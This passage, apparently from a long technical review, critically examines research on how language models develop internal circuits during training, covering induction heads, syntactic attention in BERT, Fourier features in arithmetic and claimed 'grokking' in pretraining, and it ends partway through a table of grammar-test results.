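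The number base also mattered. Models that learned six-digit addition in base 15 developed separable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. Models that learned it in base 16 developed none, which Fu and colleagues attribute to 16 not being a product of smaller numbers with no common factor.

### Fourier sparsity as a progress measure

A spectrum concentrated on a few periods is therefore poor evidence that a language model is progressing toward addition. The LSTM and the transformer trained on random numbers would both have looked promising by that standard. On modular addition, the same kind of measure could miss real progress, since some networks trained with dropout generalized well while their embeddings remained spread over many frequencies.

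*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), which looks for Fourier structure in models of modular addition, counts a frequency only if its power is more than twice that of a null baseline. A stricter threshold like this can screen out noise, but it would not remove the spikes that come from word counts, because they are a real pattern in the data. A more useful baseline for pretraining would be a model trained on text with randomized numbers.

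Probe accuracy is a better candidate because it differs between the LSTM and the transformer, but the evidence so far doesn't establish it as a progress measure. Fu and colleagues did not alter the remainders inside a model to see whether its arithmetic changed, or compare the probe with the training loss as a predictor of any later ability. In the pretraining run they followed, power and probe accuracy rose together, so neither predicted a later rise in the other. The study also wasn't designed to detect memorization followed by generalization in pretraining, since the models read the text only once and nobody compared sums they had seen with sums they hadn't.

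Restricted and excluded loss are less vulnerable to this criticism. Fu and colleagues name both the modular addition study and the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL as examples of inferring structure from spectra, but both studies also removed the waves and measured how much worse the model performed. A wave that only reflects how often different numbers occur probably would not account for nearly all of a model's accuracy on sums.

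The filters that Zhou and colleagues applied to GPT-2-XL are closely related to those two losses, but they used them on a model that had already been fine-tuned. A direct test of transfer would apply such filters at successive pretraining checkpoints, with the periods chosen beforehand, and compare the results with the model's ordinary loss on sums. Pythia-6.9B would be a reasonable choice because its checkpoints are public, Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices in it, and it answered 77% of their sums correctly. The checkpoints before step 23,000, when it learned to add, would matter most. If the waves alone gave good answers while the full model still did badly, that would resemble circuit formation. If both improved together, the waves would help explain how the model adds but would not help predict that it was about to learn.

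## Circuits followed through language model training

The modular addition measures score a known circuit at successive checkpoints, and the same procedure works for circuits unrelated to numbers. The best-known case is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked in 34 models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) studied it again in three publicly available models, two of them trained on trillions of tokens. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) followed a grammatical structure in BERT, an older type of language model, and altered the training to test whether the structure mattered.

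| | Olsson and colleagues | Xu | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Transformers with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE (1 billion of 7 billion parameters active at a time) | BERT-base, 12 layers |
| Training text | Web pages, books and code, never repeated | 300 billion tokens for Pythia, 3 and 5.1 trillion for the others | English Wikipedia and a collection of books |
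| Checkpoints | One per 50 million tokens in small models, one per doubling of steps in large ones | 8 to 10 per model, widely spaced | More frequent early than late, up to step 300,000 (about 39 billion tokens) |
| Runs | One per model | One per model | Three seeds |
| Internal measure | Attention to the token that induction would predict | The same, relative to attention elsewhere | Attention between grammatically related words |

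### How an induction head works and how to score it

Suppose a text mentions Marta Kowalski and later contains "Marta" again. To predict "Kowalski" by induction, the model needs two attention heads in different layers. The head in the lower layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Kowalski" records that "Marta" came before it. At the second "Marta", the induction head in the higher layer attends to the position with the matching record, which is that of "Kowalski", and makes "Kowalski" more likely as the next token.

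An ordinary one-layer model can't do this. A head's attention is set by comparing the current position with each earlier one, and without a lower layer, the position of "Kowalski" contains no information about the token before it.

To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues give the model a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. In ordinary text, a head might attend to the right word merely because that word fits the context, and random tokens rule this out. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token induction would predict:

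$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{i,\,m(i)+1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions in the repeated part, $m(i)$ is the earlier position of the token at position $i$, and $A_{i,j}$ is the share of the head's attention from position $i$ that goes to position $j$. To count as an induction head, a head must also raise the score of the token it attends to.

Because an induction head behaves the same way in every model, researchers can compute the prefix-matching score without the finished model, which they needed for restricted and excluded loss. Olsson and colleagues chose the circuit with some hindsight, because they had first found it in finished two-layer models, but they then applied one fixed score to all the other models.

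The score also identifies heads that do more than copy literally. In a 13-billion-parameter model, a head with a score of 0.85 helped with translation. As the model produced a German sentence, this head attended to the English and French words whose German translation came next.

### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as getting better at predicting a text as more of it becomes available. They measured it as the difference between the average loss on the 50th token and on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, the difference was below 0.15 early in training and then jumped to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The difference barely changed afterwards and was about the same in a two-layer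 model as in one with 13 billion parameters.

The jump occurred between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models. Over the same period, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly. The overall loss also briefly fell faster, leaving a small bump in a curve that otherwise flattened steadily. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

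This is good evidence of a phase change, because all-or-nothing scoring alone can't produce a jump in the difference between two losses. Individual predictions also changed as expected from copying. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" after earlier mentions, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then.

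However, the heads and the ability appeared together. The small models have about 40 checkpoints in their window, enough to reveal a long lead, and Olsson and colleagues report none. The order is unknown in the large models because only one of their checkpoints falls inside the window. They have one at 2.15 billion tokens and, at the original batch size, the next at 4.3 billion. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that two events coinciding is weak evidence when there are only about 15 points in time.

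They also say that no scheduled change in the training settings explains the bump. This is less clear for the small models, because the learning rate was still increasing until 1.5 billion tokens, which is inside their window. Their experiments with a modified architecture support the claim better.

### Moving the phase change

If in-context learning depends on induction heads, making these heads easier to build should make the ability appear sooner. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the keys, the information at each position that heads compare with the current token when deciding where to attend. In the modified models, each head mixes the key of a position with the key of the one before:

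$$k_j^{\text{new}} = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns a separate $s$ between 0 and 1 for each head. A head can now access information about the token before each position without relying on a lower layer, so one layer is enough for induction.

With this change, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier. The ordinary comparison models had the same training schedule, so the schedule alone can't determine when the phase change happens. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate induction heads, because the new keys would also help any other mechanism that needs pairs of neighbouring tokens.

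Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time from the small models at every checkpoint. In models without MLP layers, nearly all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change until the end of training. This ablation is the nearest equivalent here to excluded loss, but it lacked the long lead that excluded loss had in modular addition. Removing induction heads began to have an effect only when in-context learning itself began to improve.

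This method could have missed an early contribution from the lower-layer head. When Olsson and colleagues removed a head, they kept every other head's attention pattern fixed. The lower-layer head mainly determines where the induction head attends, so with the patterns fixed, the induction head would still attend to the right place after the lower-layer head was removed. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the large models, and they call their evidence for those models correlational.

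The simple description of the circuit is also incomplete. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with an exact rule. The rule accounted for about 65% of the head's contribution to the loss, and another 10% when it also matched pairs of preceding tokens. A prefix-matching score can therefore be high while part of the head's behavior remains unexplained.

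### Induction heads in longer training runs

Xu looked for the same heads with a slightly different test. It uses 2,000 sequences, each containing random filler, a pair of tokens AB, more filler and then A again. A head's selectivity is its attention to B divided by its average attention to other positions, and a head with a selectivity of at least 50 counts as an induction head.

The study also followed attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. The table gives the first checkpoint, in billions of training tokens, at which each model reached a given stage.

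| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint | 0.002 | 2 | 20 |
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| At least 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| At least 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| Final checkpoint | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |

All three models had induction heads within about the first 2% of training, like the large models in the 2022 study. These dates are upper limits, because OLMoE already had induction heads at its first available checkpoint and Pythia's date follows a gap that begins at 1.1 billion tokens. In a separate check of the threshold, Xu found a head with a selectivity of 125 in Pythia at about 2.1 billion tokens. Induction heads therefore began to form in Pythia well before 6 billion tokens, at about the same stage as in the small models of 2022.

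In OLMo and OLMoE, half of the heads took 11 to 21 times as many tokens to become sinks as the induction heads took to form. Xu concludes that these are separate transitions. Xu calls the sink transition sharp in OLMo, because the share of sinks rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints, and gradual in OLMoE, where it rose from 3.5% to 42% between 20 and 104 billion tokens. But the OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, so the share rose at about the same rate per token in both models. The contrast comes mostly from plotting tokens on a logarithmic scale. Xu also did not test whether any ability changed as the sinks formed, so even a sharp internal transition here would not count as a progress measure.

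### An early signal in the heads themselves

The closest Xu comes to a progress measure is the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a head's output uses across the test sequences:

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the output's total squared size that lies along direction $i$. The ratio is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction, and it grows as they spread over more. For the strongest induction head in Pythia, it developed as follows:

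| Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 | 48.1 | 172 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 182 |

The participation ratio had increased tenfold by 0.54 billion tokens, when the head still barely attended to the token it would later copy. Xu describes this as a lead of about 12 times in tokens, but that figure only compares the dates of two checkpoints. The participation ratio rose between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity passed 50 between 1.07 and 6.3 billion, so the true lead could be from 2 to 47 times. The participation ratio rose first in all ten induction heads that Xu sampled across the three models.

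This is still a weak warning that a model is about to learn induction. Xu picked the ten heads from the finished models and then traced them back through training, and a high participation ratio is not specific to induction. When Xu ranked heads by their ratio over all of training, attention sinks and general-purpose heads in the first two layers ranked above the induction heads. Someone watching the run at 0.54 billion tokens would have seen that this head was starting to do something, but not what. The ratio also halved before selectivity rose, so it is not very smooth.

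Selectivity describes the model's internals. The study did not track copying accuracy across checkpoints, so it shows that one internal change came before another, but not whether either came before the ability to copy.

### Heads that drop out of the circuit

Selecting heads from the finished model also misses heads that were strong early in training but later weakened. Xu rescored every head at every checkpoint and compared the first group to pass the test with the final group. Only about a third of the heads in either group were in both. In OLMo the difference came entirely from heads that joined later, while Pythia and OLMoE also lost strong early heads. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

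To see whether the lost heads still mattered, Xu removed them at the final checkpoint and compared the effect with that of removing random heads in the same layers. In Pythia, the lost heads had become attention sinks. Removing them lowered accuracy on the copying test by 10 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but made no difference at the final checkpoint.

One of the lost heads in OLMoE was still important. It had stopped attending to the token to be copied and now attended to the previous occurrence of the current token, which Xu regards as an earlier step of the same circuit. Although its induction selectivity had fallen to 1, removing it lowered accuracy on this test by 3.1 points, a large part of the about 4 to 5% that remained at the final checkpoint. A falling score for one step of a circuit is therefore poor evidence that the model has stopped using the head.

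The 10-point drop also implies that accuracy was at least 10% when the circuit formed, so the models became worse at copying in random text as training continued. Random text tests the mechanism cleanly, but it may become less representative of how a model uses that mechanism on ordinary text.

### Grammatical structure in BERT

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical links between words, a pattern they call syntactic attention structure. In "the dog chased small cats", for example, "small" depends on "cats", and "cats" depends on "chased". To measure the pattern, they choose the head that best finds each type of link, then count how often the word with the strongest attention is the right one.

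The measure of behaviour is BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has a grammatical sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", and an ungrammatical one, such as "These patients do respect himself". A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

In all three seeds, the loss dropped steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The attention structure formed abruptly at the start of the drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score rose sharply only after that, as the loss kept falling. Chen and colleagues found the same two jumps with continuous versions of both measures, so the order doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

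They date each jump by finding the step $t$ at which a curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply:

$$\arg\max_t \; \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

The formula compares the change over the next $\Delta$ steps with the change over the previous $\Delta$ steps. It can date a transition only in retrospect, because it needs measurements from after the jump and picking the sharpest bend requires the whole curve.

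The internal structure appeared before the grammatical ability here, but it appeared abruptly, just as the loss began to drop. The attention score therefore fails two of the tests for a progress measure, because it rises no more smoothly than the ability and gives no earlier warning than the loss.

### Suppressing and encouraging the structure

The more valuable part of the study is its intervention. Chen and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

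$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j)$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss on the hidden words. The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention any head gives between the two words, summed over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes this attention, and a negative one rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds.

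| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When the structure was suppressed, neither jump clearly appeared and the model ended up worse at grammar. The table suggests that the penalty didn't simply make the model worse in every respect, because the suppressed model at 300,000 steps had almost exactly the same loss as the ordinary model at 100,000 but scored 12 points lower on BLiMP. The models with encouraged structure had a higher loss than either but did as well on grammar as the ordinary ones.

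Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. That is somewhat too strong, since the suppressed models still did better than guessing, and they also accept that a model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it lost. They don't report a run that penalized attention between unrelated words to the same degree, so part of the damage could come from restricting attention in general.

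Encouraging this structure throughout training did not change the BLiMP score by more than the margin of error. Across 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between how much of the structure a finished model had and how well it did on grammar. They suggest that the structure only needs to reach a certain level, because in the encouraged models the BLiMP score jumped before the structure had stopped growing. If so, the attention score could help show when a model is ready to learn grammar but would be a poor predictor of how well it will learn it.

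They also suppressed the structure for different lengths of time before lifting the penalty, an experiment similar to the forked runs that Barez and colleagues recommend. After a brief suppression, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, although the resulting improvement in the model was no longer significant at 300,000 steps. After a long suppression, the jump never occurred. The worst time to lift the penalty was around step 6,000, when the suppressed model was in the middle of a different transition. Chen and colleagues believe that the model was learning to rely on more distant words instead of grammatical neighbours, and that this strategy competes with the grammatical one.

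The same structure can therefore help or hinder depending on when it forms, and an observer could not have told which from its rising score alone.

### What intervening during training adds

Ablating a finished model takes much less compute than retraining it, but the result is harder to interpret. A component may be left over from an earlier stage of training and no longer useful, while later components have adjusted to its presence. Removing it would then damage the model even though the ability never depended on it. Chen and colleagues cite this possibility as their reason for intervening during training, which gives the model time to adapt and find another solution.

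That time to adapt also makes a negative result ambiguous. If an ability still appears after researchers suppress a circuit, the circuit may be irrelevant to it, or training may have produced a substitute. Researchers would have to look inside the altered model to find out which.

The modified keys and the attention penalty also act on a whole mechanism at once, so neither reveals which part of the circuit takes longest to form. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh et al., 2024) fixes one part of the induction circuit in a chosen state during training and examines how quickly the rest develops. If supplying a finished lower-layer head removed most of the delay, the slow formation of that head would explain the plateau, and tracking that head's development might give advance warning.

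Copying and grammar are also general skills that apply to any text, whereas a model has to learn each fact from particular passages. A separate line of work, including *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), covers how models acquire facts.

### Why a hidden build-up is not yet grokking

If more closely spaced checkpoints showed the lower-layer head forming long before the model could copy, that would be hidden progress, like the slow growth of the relevant weights in the parity networks. It still would not be grokking, because the 2022 models never saw the same training text twice and so could not do well on familiar examples before new ones.

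Random sequences already test the model on text that is new to it, but the comparison also needs passages that appear many times in the training data. The model could complete "Marta" from memory in a familiar passage, while in a new one it would have to look back at the earlier mention. If it completed the familiar passages correctly long before it could copy in new ones, copying would be a case of delayed generalization. The claim that language models "grok to copy" needs evidence of this kind, not just a late, sudden improvement in copying.

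The two settings also differ in what the model relies on before the new circuit forms. Early in training, a language model lowers its loss by learning simple statistics, such as which token usually follows another, and these also hold in text it has never seen. Induction heads therefore add a better general method to a cruder one. In modular addition, the early solution was a table of memorized answers that was useless for new sums. The loss can level off and then fall in both cases, so the shape of the curve doesn't distinguish them.

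The term "memorization phase" can also mislead. Chen and colleagues use it for the period in BERT's training between the formation of the attention structure and the rise in grammatical ability, because general measures of complexity (a family that also includes the local learning coefficient) rose during that period and declined for most of the rest of training. They did not find that the model was fitting its training text while failing on new text. The order also differs from modular addition, where memorization came before the general circuit.

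There is also no sign of cleanup, the phase in which the modular addition network's weights shrank. The BERT weights that Chen and colleagues measured grew throughout training, and grew faster once grammatical ability appeared. This is closer to the progression Huang and colleagues observed, in which the weights also grew.

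## Studies that report delayed generalization in pretraining

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) followed a small model as it learned to repeat random strings, and they claim that language models "grok to copy". In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, the conference version of *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) report "local grokking" in OLMoE on tasks such as math and code. Muckatira and colleagues report that small models get grammar right first for phrases in their training text and only later for other phrases.

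Each study had to choose its own substitutes for training and test performance, and its results depend heavily on that choice.

| | Lv and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Muckatira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 162 million parameters | 7 billion, of which 1 billion are active at a time | 35, 60 and 130 million |
| Training text | 40 billion tokens | About 5 trillion tokens | About 200 million tokens |
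| Substitute for training performance | Loss on the pretraining text | Loss on sampled pretraining texts | Accuracy on sentence pairs whose key phrase occurs in the text |
| Substitute for test performance | Copying random strings | Benchmark accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy on pairs whose key phrase does not occur |
| Reported delay | About 10 billion tokens | 120,000 to 485,000 steps | 100 to 900 steps |

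### Copying random strings

Each test in the copying study contains 50 random strings averaging 18 tokens. The test then repeats the first 12 tokens of one string, and the model has to produce the six that followed them. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and rose sharply at around 15 billion.

The improvement comes late, but the two curves measure different tasks. The loss covers everything that helps to predict ordinary text, while the accuracy covers one skill. The experiment doesn't show that the model could copy in familiar passages while failing to copy in new ones.

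When reviewers raised the mismatch, Lv and colleagues argued that copying on ordinary text had already stopped improving, because the benefit the model got from earlier context (the measure Olsson and colleagues used) settled after about 1.85 billion tokens. However, that measure averages over every way context can help, and it doesn't show whether the model had seen a passage before. The delay is therefore between gaining a general benefit from context and copying meaningless strings exactly. The scoring may also lengthen the delay, since a model that gets each token right 80% of the time would get all six right only about 26% of the time.

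The surge is better described as a possible phase change than as grokking. Confirming even a phase change would require a continuous score for copying.

Lv and colleagues draw two more parallels with grokking. First, models trained with half or double the batch size learned to copy after about the same number of steps, roughly 38,000, despite seeing very different amounts of text. They compare this with Wang and colleagues' finding that the amount of data does not affect the speed of grokking. The comparison is loose, because Wang and colleagues' delay stayed constant in epochs, so a larger dataset took more steps. Second, regularization helped. Dropout on the attention layers moved the surge from 15 billion tokens to 10 billion, and both dropout and weight decay raised the final accuracy. But models without dropout or weight decay also surged, whereas the modular addition network did not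 grok without regularization.

The batch-size experiment is more useful as evidence that training loss doesn't fully capture how well a model copies. Models with similar losses differed widely in copying ability, depending on how many steps they had taken. An internal measure of copying could therefore reveal differences that the loss curve does not show.

A run of 40 billion tokens may also cover only the early part of a model's development. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2-7B, the direct contribution of the heads that favour copying peaked after 9 billion tokens and had fallen by more than 85% at 336 billion.

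### What counts as memorized in OLMoE

Li and colleagues compare a model's performance on its own training texts with its performance on benchmarks. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000. They sampled 10,000 pretraining texts for each of four domains (math, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry).

They count a text as memorized from step $t^*$ if its average loss per token, $\ell$, is low from then on and stays close to its final value:

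$$\ell(t) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad |\ell(t)-\ell(T)| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } t \ge t^*$$

$T$ is the last checkpoint and $\delta$ is 0.05. They chose $\varepsilon$ separately for each domain so that 20 to 25% of the texts qualified before the end of training. Grokking then means benchmark accuracy rises long after the loss on the training texts has settled.

This is a weak criterion for memorization. Li and colleagues tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 1.5 to 2.0 to check whether their results depended on it. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of only about 14%, whereas the modular addition network had a training loss close to zero. A text can also have a low loss simply because it is easy to predict, so to show memorization, one would have to compare it with equally predictable text that the model never trained on.

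A text may count as memorized before the model has trained on it. At step 5,000, OLMoE had completed less than half a percent of its 1.1 million steps. If the sampled texts are spread evenly through training, it had trained on at most about 45 of the 10,000 in each domain, so any others that counted as memorized at that checkpoint had not yet appeared in training.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text may settle before the model trains on that text. They attribute this to "interpolation or composition of learned data" and note that earlier work might have called it generalization. It is generalization by the usual definition, so the delay they report may partly be between an easier kind of generalization and a harder one.

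### How the grouping produces a delay

They find no global grokking in OLMoE, in which most of the training data and most of the benchmark questions would each change together. Their claim concerns smaller groups. They sort the training texts by the checkpoint at which each text's loss settles, and the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answers them consistently correctly. A sentence-embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, then measures how similar the groups are on average. Finally, a matching algorithm pairs the groups one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They present four pairs from math:

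| Loss on training texts settles | Benchmark answers settle | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5,000 | Step 125,000 | 120,000 steps |
| Step 125,000 | Step 490,000 | 365,000 steps |
| Step 245,000 | Step 615,000 | 370,000 steps |
| Step 370,000 | Step 855,000 | 485,000 steps |

In each pair of groups, the loss curve flattens and accuracy jumps much later, but sorting by the step at which each item settles guarantees both shapes. A group of questions selected because the model answers them reliably from step 490,000 will show a jump at about that step, whatever caused it. The analysis also focuses on questions that the model eventually gets right, which leaves out the failures. The delay is the difference between the steps used to define the two groups, so the only open question is which groups are similar in content.

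That matching provides little evidence. All the texts and questions in a domain are about the same subject, and averaging over a whole group removes much of what distinguishes them. If there were one benchmark group for each of the ten checkpoints, about one random matching in four would pair each of the four earliest training groups with a benchmark group that settles later.

One-to-one matching also limits how common such delays can be. The training groups settle at nine different checkpoints, the last at step 980,000. If all nine have partners, their delays add up to at most about 1.1 million steps under any matching. The four delays in the table add up to 1.34 million, so at least one of the other five pairs would have a negative delay, with the model answering the benchmark questions before it had "memorized" the related texts.

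Li and colleagues also conclude from these pairs that harder material takes longer to generalize, since the later groups have longer delays. Four pairs drawn from the earliest groups in a single domain are too few to support this. A useful control would match math texts with commonsense questions. If the delays looked the same, they would be weak evidence of a link between particular texts and particular questions.

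### Accuracy after fine-tuning

OLMoE's early checkpoints follow instructions badly, so Li and colleagues fine-tune each one before testing it. They use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For math, they train for three epochs on math problems with solutions.

Muckatira and colleagues object that fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the dynamics come from pretraining alone. A checkpoint's score reflects both what it learned in pretraining and how readily it learns from the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues repeated the commonsense analysis with LoRA matrices of twice the rank and got similar results. This shows that the rank matters little, but it does not separate the two influences.

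Muckatira and colleagues also object that the study defines grokking through the training loss, without a validation split, so nobody can tell whether the model did better on seen examples of a task than on unseen ones.

### Measuring the routes through the model

Even if the delays are an artefact of the grouping, the study's two internal measures could still track progress. Both rely on the structure of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Most other models use all their neurons on every token, so they don't produce a record of which parts handled a text.

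Li and colleagues represent a text's route through the model as a string. In each layer, they rank the experts by their average routing weight over the text's tokens and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for 70% of the weight. They then join the numbers of the kept experts from all 16 layers. The pathway distance between two texts is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. A falling distance is supposed to mean that the model handles related texts in increasingly similar ways.

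After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the distance within that group declined. It fell most steeply in the early layers but increased in the last layer. But the changes were small. Averaged over all domains, the distance stayed between about 525 and 555, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that most texts shared nearly identical routes at first.

The distance also depends on how many experts are listed. It was around 355 with a cutoff of 50% of the weight and around 655 with a cutoff of 80%. If the router concentrated its weight on slightly fewer experts, the strings would get shorter and the distance would fall, even if the texts shared no more experts than before.

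Li and colleagues tested a related explanation by comparing the distance with routing entropy, which is high when the router spreads its weight evenly. The correlation was only 0.24 over 141,530 pairs of texts. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a weak relationship across individual pairs can still account for a shift of a few percent in the average. Their comparison of math texts with code is a better control. The distance between the two fluctuated without consistently declining, so the change within domains is probably not a side effect of something that alters all routing equally.

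### A consistency score with two opposite meanings

The second measure, pathway consistency, follows one text from layer to layer. The router has a list of numbers for each expert, which acts as the expert's address. Averaging these lists, weighted by how much the text uses each expert, gives a routing vector $e_l$ for layer $l$. With $L$ layers, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

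$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\frac{\cos(e_l,e_{l+1})}{\max_k \cos(e_k,e_{k+1})}.$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so smooth routing makes the sum large and $C$ small. The paper also says that higher values of $C$ mean more erratic transitions. Yet its graphs show "consistency" rising during training, which the paper calls an improvement, and it treats the positive correlations with accuracy in its tables as the desired result.

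The conference version still contains both. The graphs may show the average cosine without the "1 minus", in which case routing became smoother. If they show $C$ as defined, routing became more erratic as accuracy improved, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The first explanation is more likely, because the text describes smoother routing throughout, but the published formula and results can't both be right. The scales of the two measures also appear to be swapped in a graph that plots them against accuracy.

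Another problem is that each cosine is divided by the largest one, so the average can rise just because the two most similar layers become less alike.

### Correlations from a handful of checkpoints

The case for using these measures to monitor training depends on how closely they follow benchmark accuracy. The table gives Spearman (rank) correlations, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed.

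| Compared with benchmark accuracy | Math | Code | Commonsense | Organic chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.9487 | −0.9276 | −0.9747 | −0.9487 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.9487 | 0.9856 | 0.9747 | 0.9487 |
| Training loss | −0.2108 | −0.2052 | 0.4104 | 0.9487 |

Although the study has ten checkpoints, Li and colleagues computed these correlations only from the point at which accuracy in each domain begins its sustained rise. They don't say how many checkpoints remain, but the coefficients reveal it. If $n$ checkpoints are in perfect order except that two of them tie on one of the quantities, the correlation is

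$$r = \sqrt{1-\frac{6}{n^3-n}}.$$

This gives 0.9487 for four checkpoints, 0.9747 for five, 0.9856 for six and 0.9970 for ten. The commonsense figures therefore come from five checkpoints, and the pathway figures for code from six. The math and chemistry figures come from four, or from five with two ties. The loss figures for code fit five checkpoints, not six, so the code comparison uses different sets of checkpoints for pathway and loss.

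With so few points, a near-perfect correlation is easy to get. A measure that ranked four checkpoints at random would match their order by accuracy, or exactly reverse it, one time in twelve. These checkpoints also come from a period chosen for its rising accuracy, so anything that rises or falls steadily during training, including the step number, would correlate with accuracy about as well. Li and colleagues compare their measures with the training and validation loss but not with the step number.

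In the chemistry column, training loss correlates with accuracy exactly as strongly as pathway consistency does. Li and colleagues dismiss the training loss result because the sign is wrong, since lower loss should accompany higher accuracy. That is reasonable, but a quantity they consider uninformative still reached a correlation of 0.9487.

They repeated the analysis on nanoMoE, a 55-million-parameter model trained on about 25 billion tokens. It answered the benchmark questions without fine-tuning, which meets one of the objections. The distance again fell and the consistency score again rose after the loss on a group of texts had settled, and both correlated strongly with accuracy on four benchmarks. The paper says this analysis used all ten checkpoints, but it reports rank correlations such as −0.9 and 0.8, which are possible with five checkpoints without ties but not with ten. One Pearson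 correlation is −1.0000, which would put the checkpoints almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern that is rare in measured accuracies.

Li and colleagues support the measures with a theorem about a one-layer mixture-of-experts model. Part of its bound on the error grows with the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent patterns that the model can fit:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}$$

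Here the $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of a matrix recording how similarly the model treats each pair of inputs, and $\lambda$ is the regularization strength. If the inputs share routes, a few eigenvalues dominate and the dimension is small. In a simulation on artificial data, the dimension was smaller when the pathway distance was smaller. The theorem assumes that the router is fixed and the other weights stay close to their starting values, whereas the claim about OLMoE is about how routing changes over a million steps. Another part of the bound can grow when the model treats different inputs too similarly, so shared routes are not always an advantage.

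Both measures take little compute and need only training text, so they would be attractive if they worked. So far they have correlated with accuracy across a few checkpoints, but nobody has tested whether changing the routing changes accuracy.

### Splitting a grammar test by exposure

Muckatira and colleagues come closer to a real train-test split, because both of their groups contain the same kind of question, scored the same way and without fine-tuning. They use sentence pairs from BLiMP, the grammar test that Chen and colleagues applied to BERT. For each pair, they find the critical phrase, the shortest continuous piece that contains both the grammatical difference and the context needed to judge it. In "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches".

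They then searched all the text that their models saw in 2,000 training steps. A pair counts as exposed if either of its phrases appears in that text word for word, and as unexposed otherwise. The delay is the number of steps from when the exposed group reaches 80% accuracy to when the unexposed group does. The table shows the results for three runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

| Type of grammar | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Delay in each run (steps) |
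|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this sketch") | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Subject and verb, verb changed ("Paula references") | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, noun changed ("students perform") | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past forms ("the mushroom went") | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences with "there" ("There is soon to") | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

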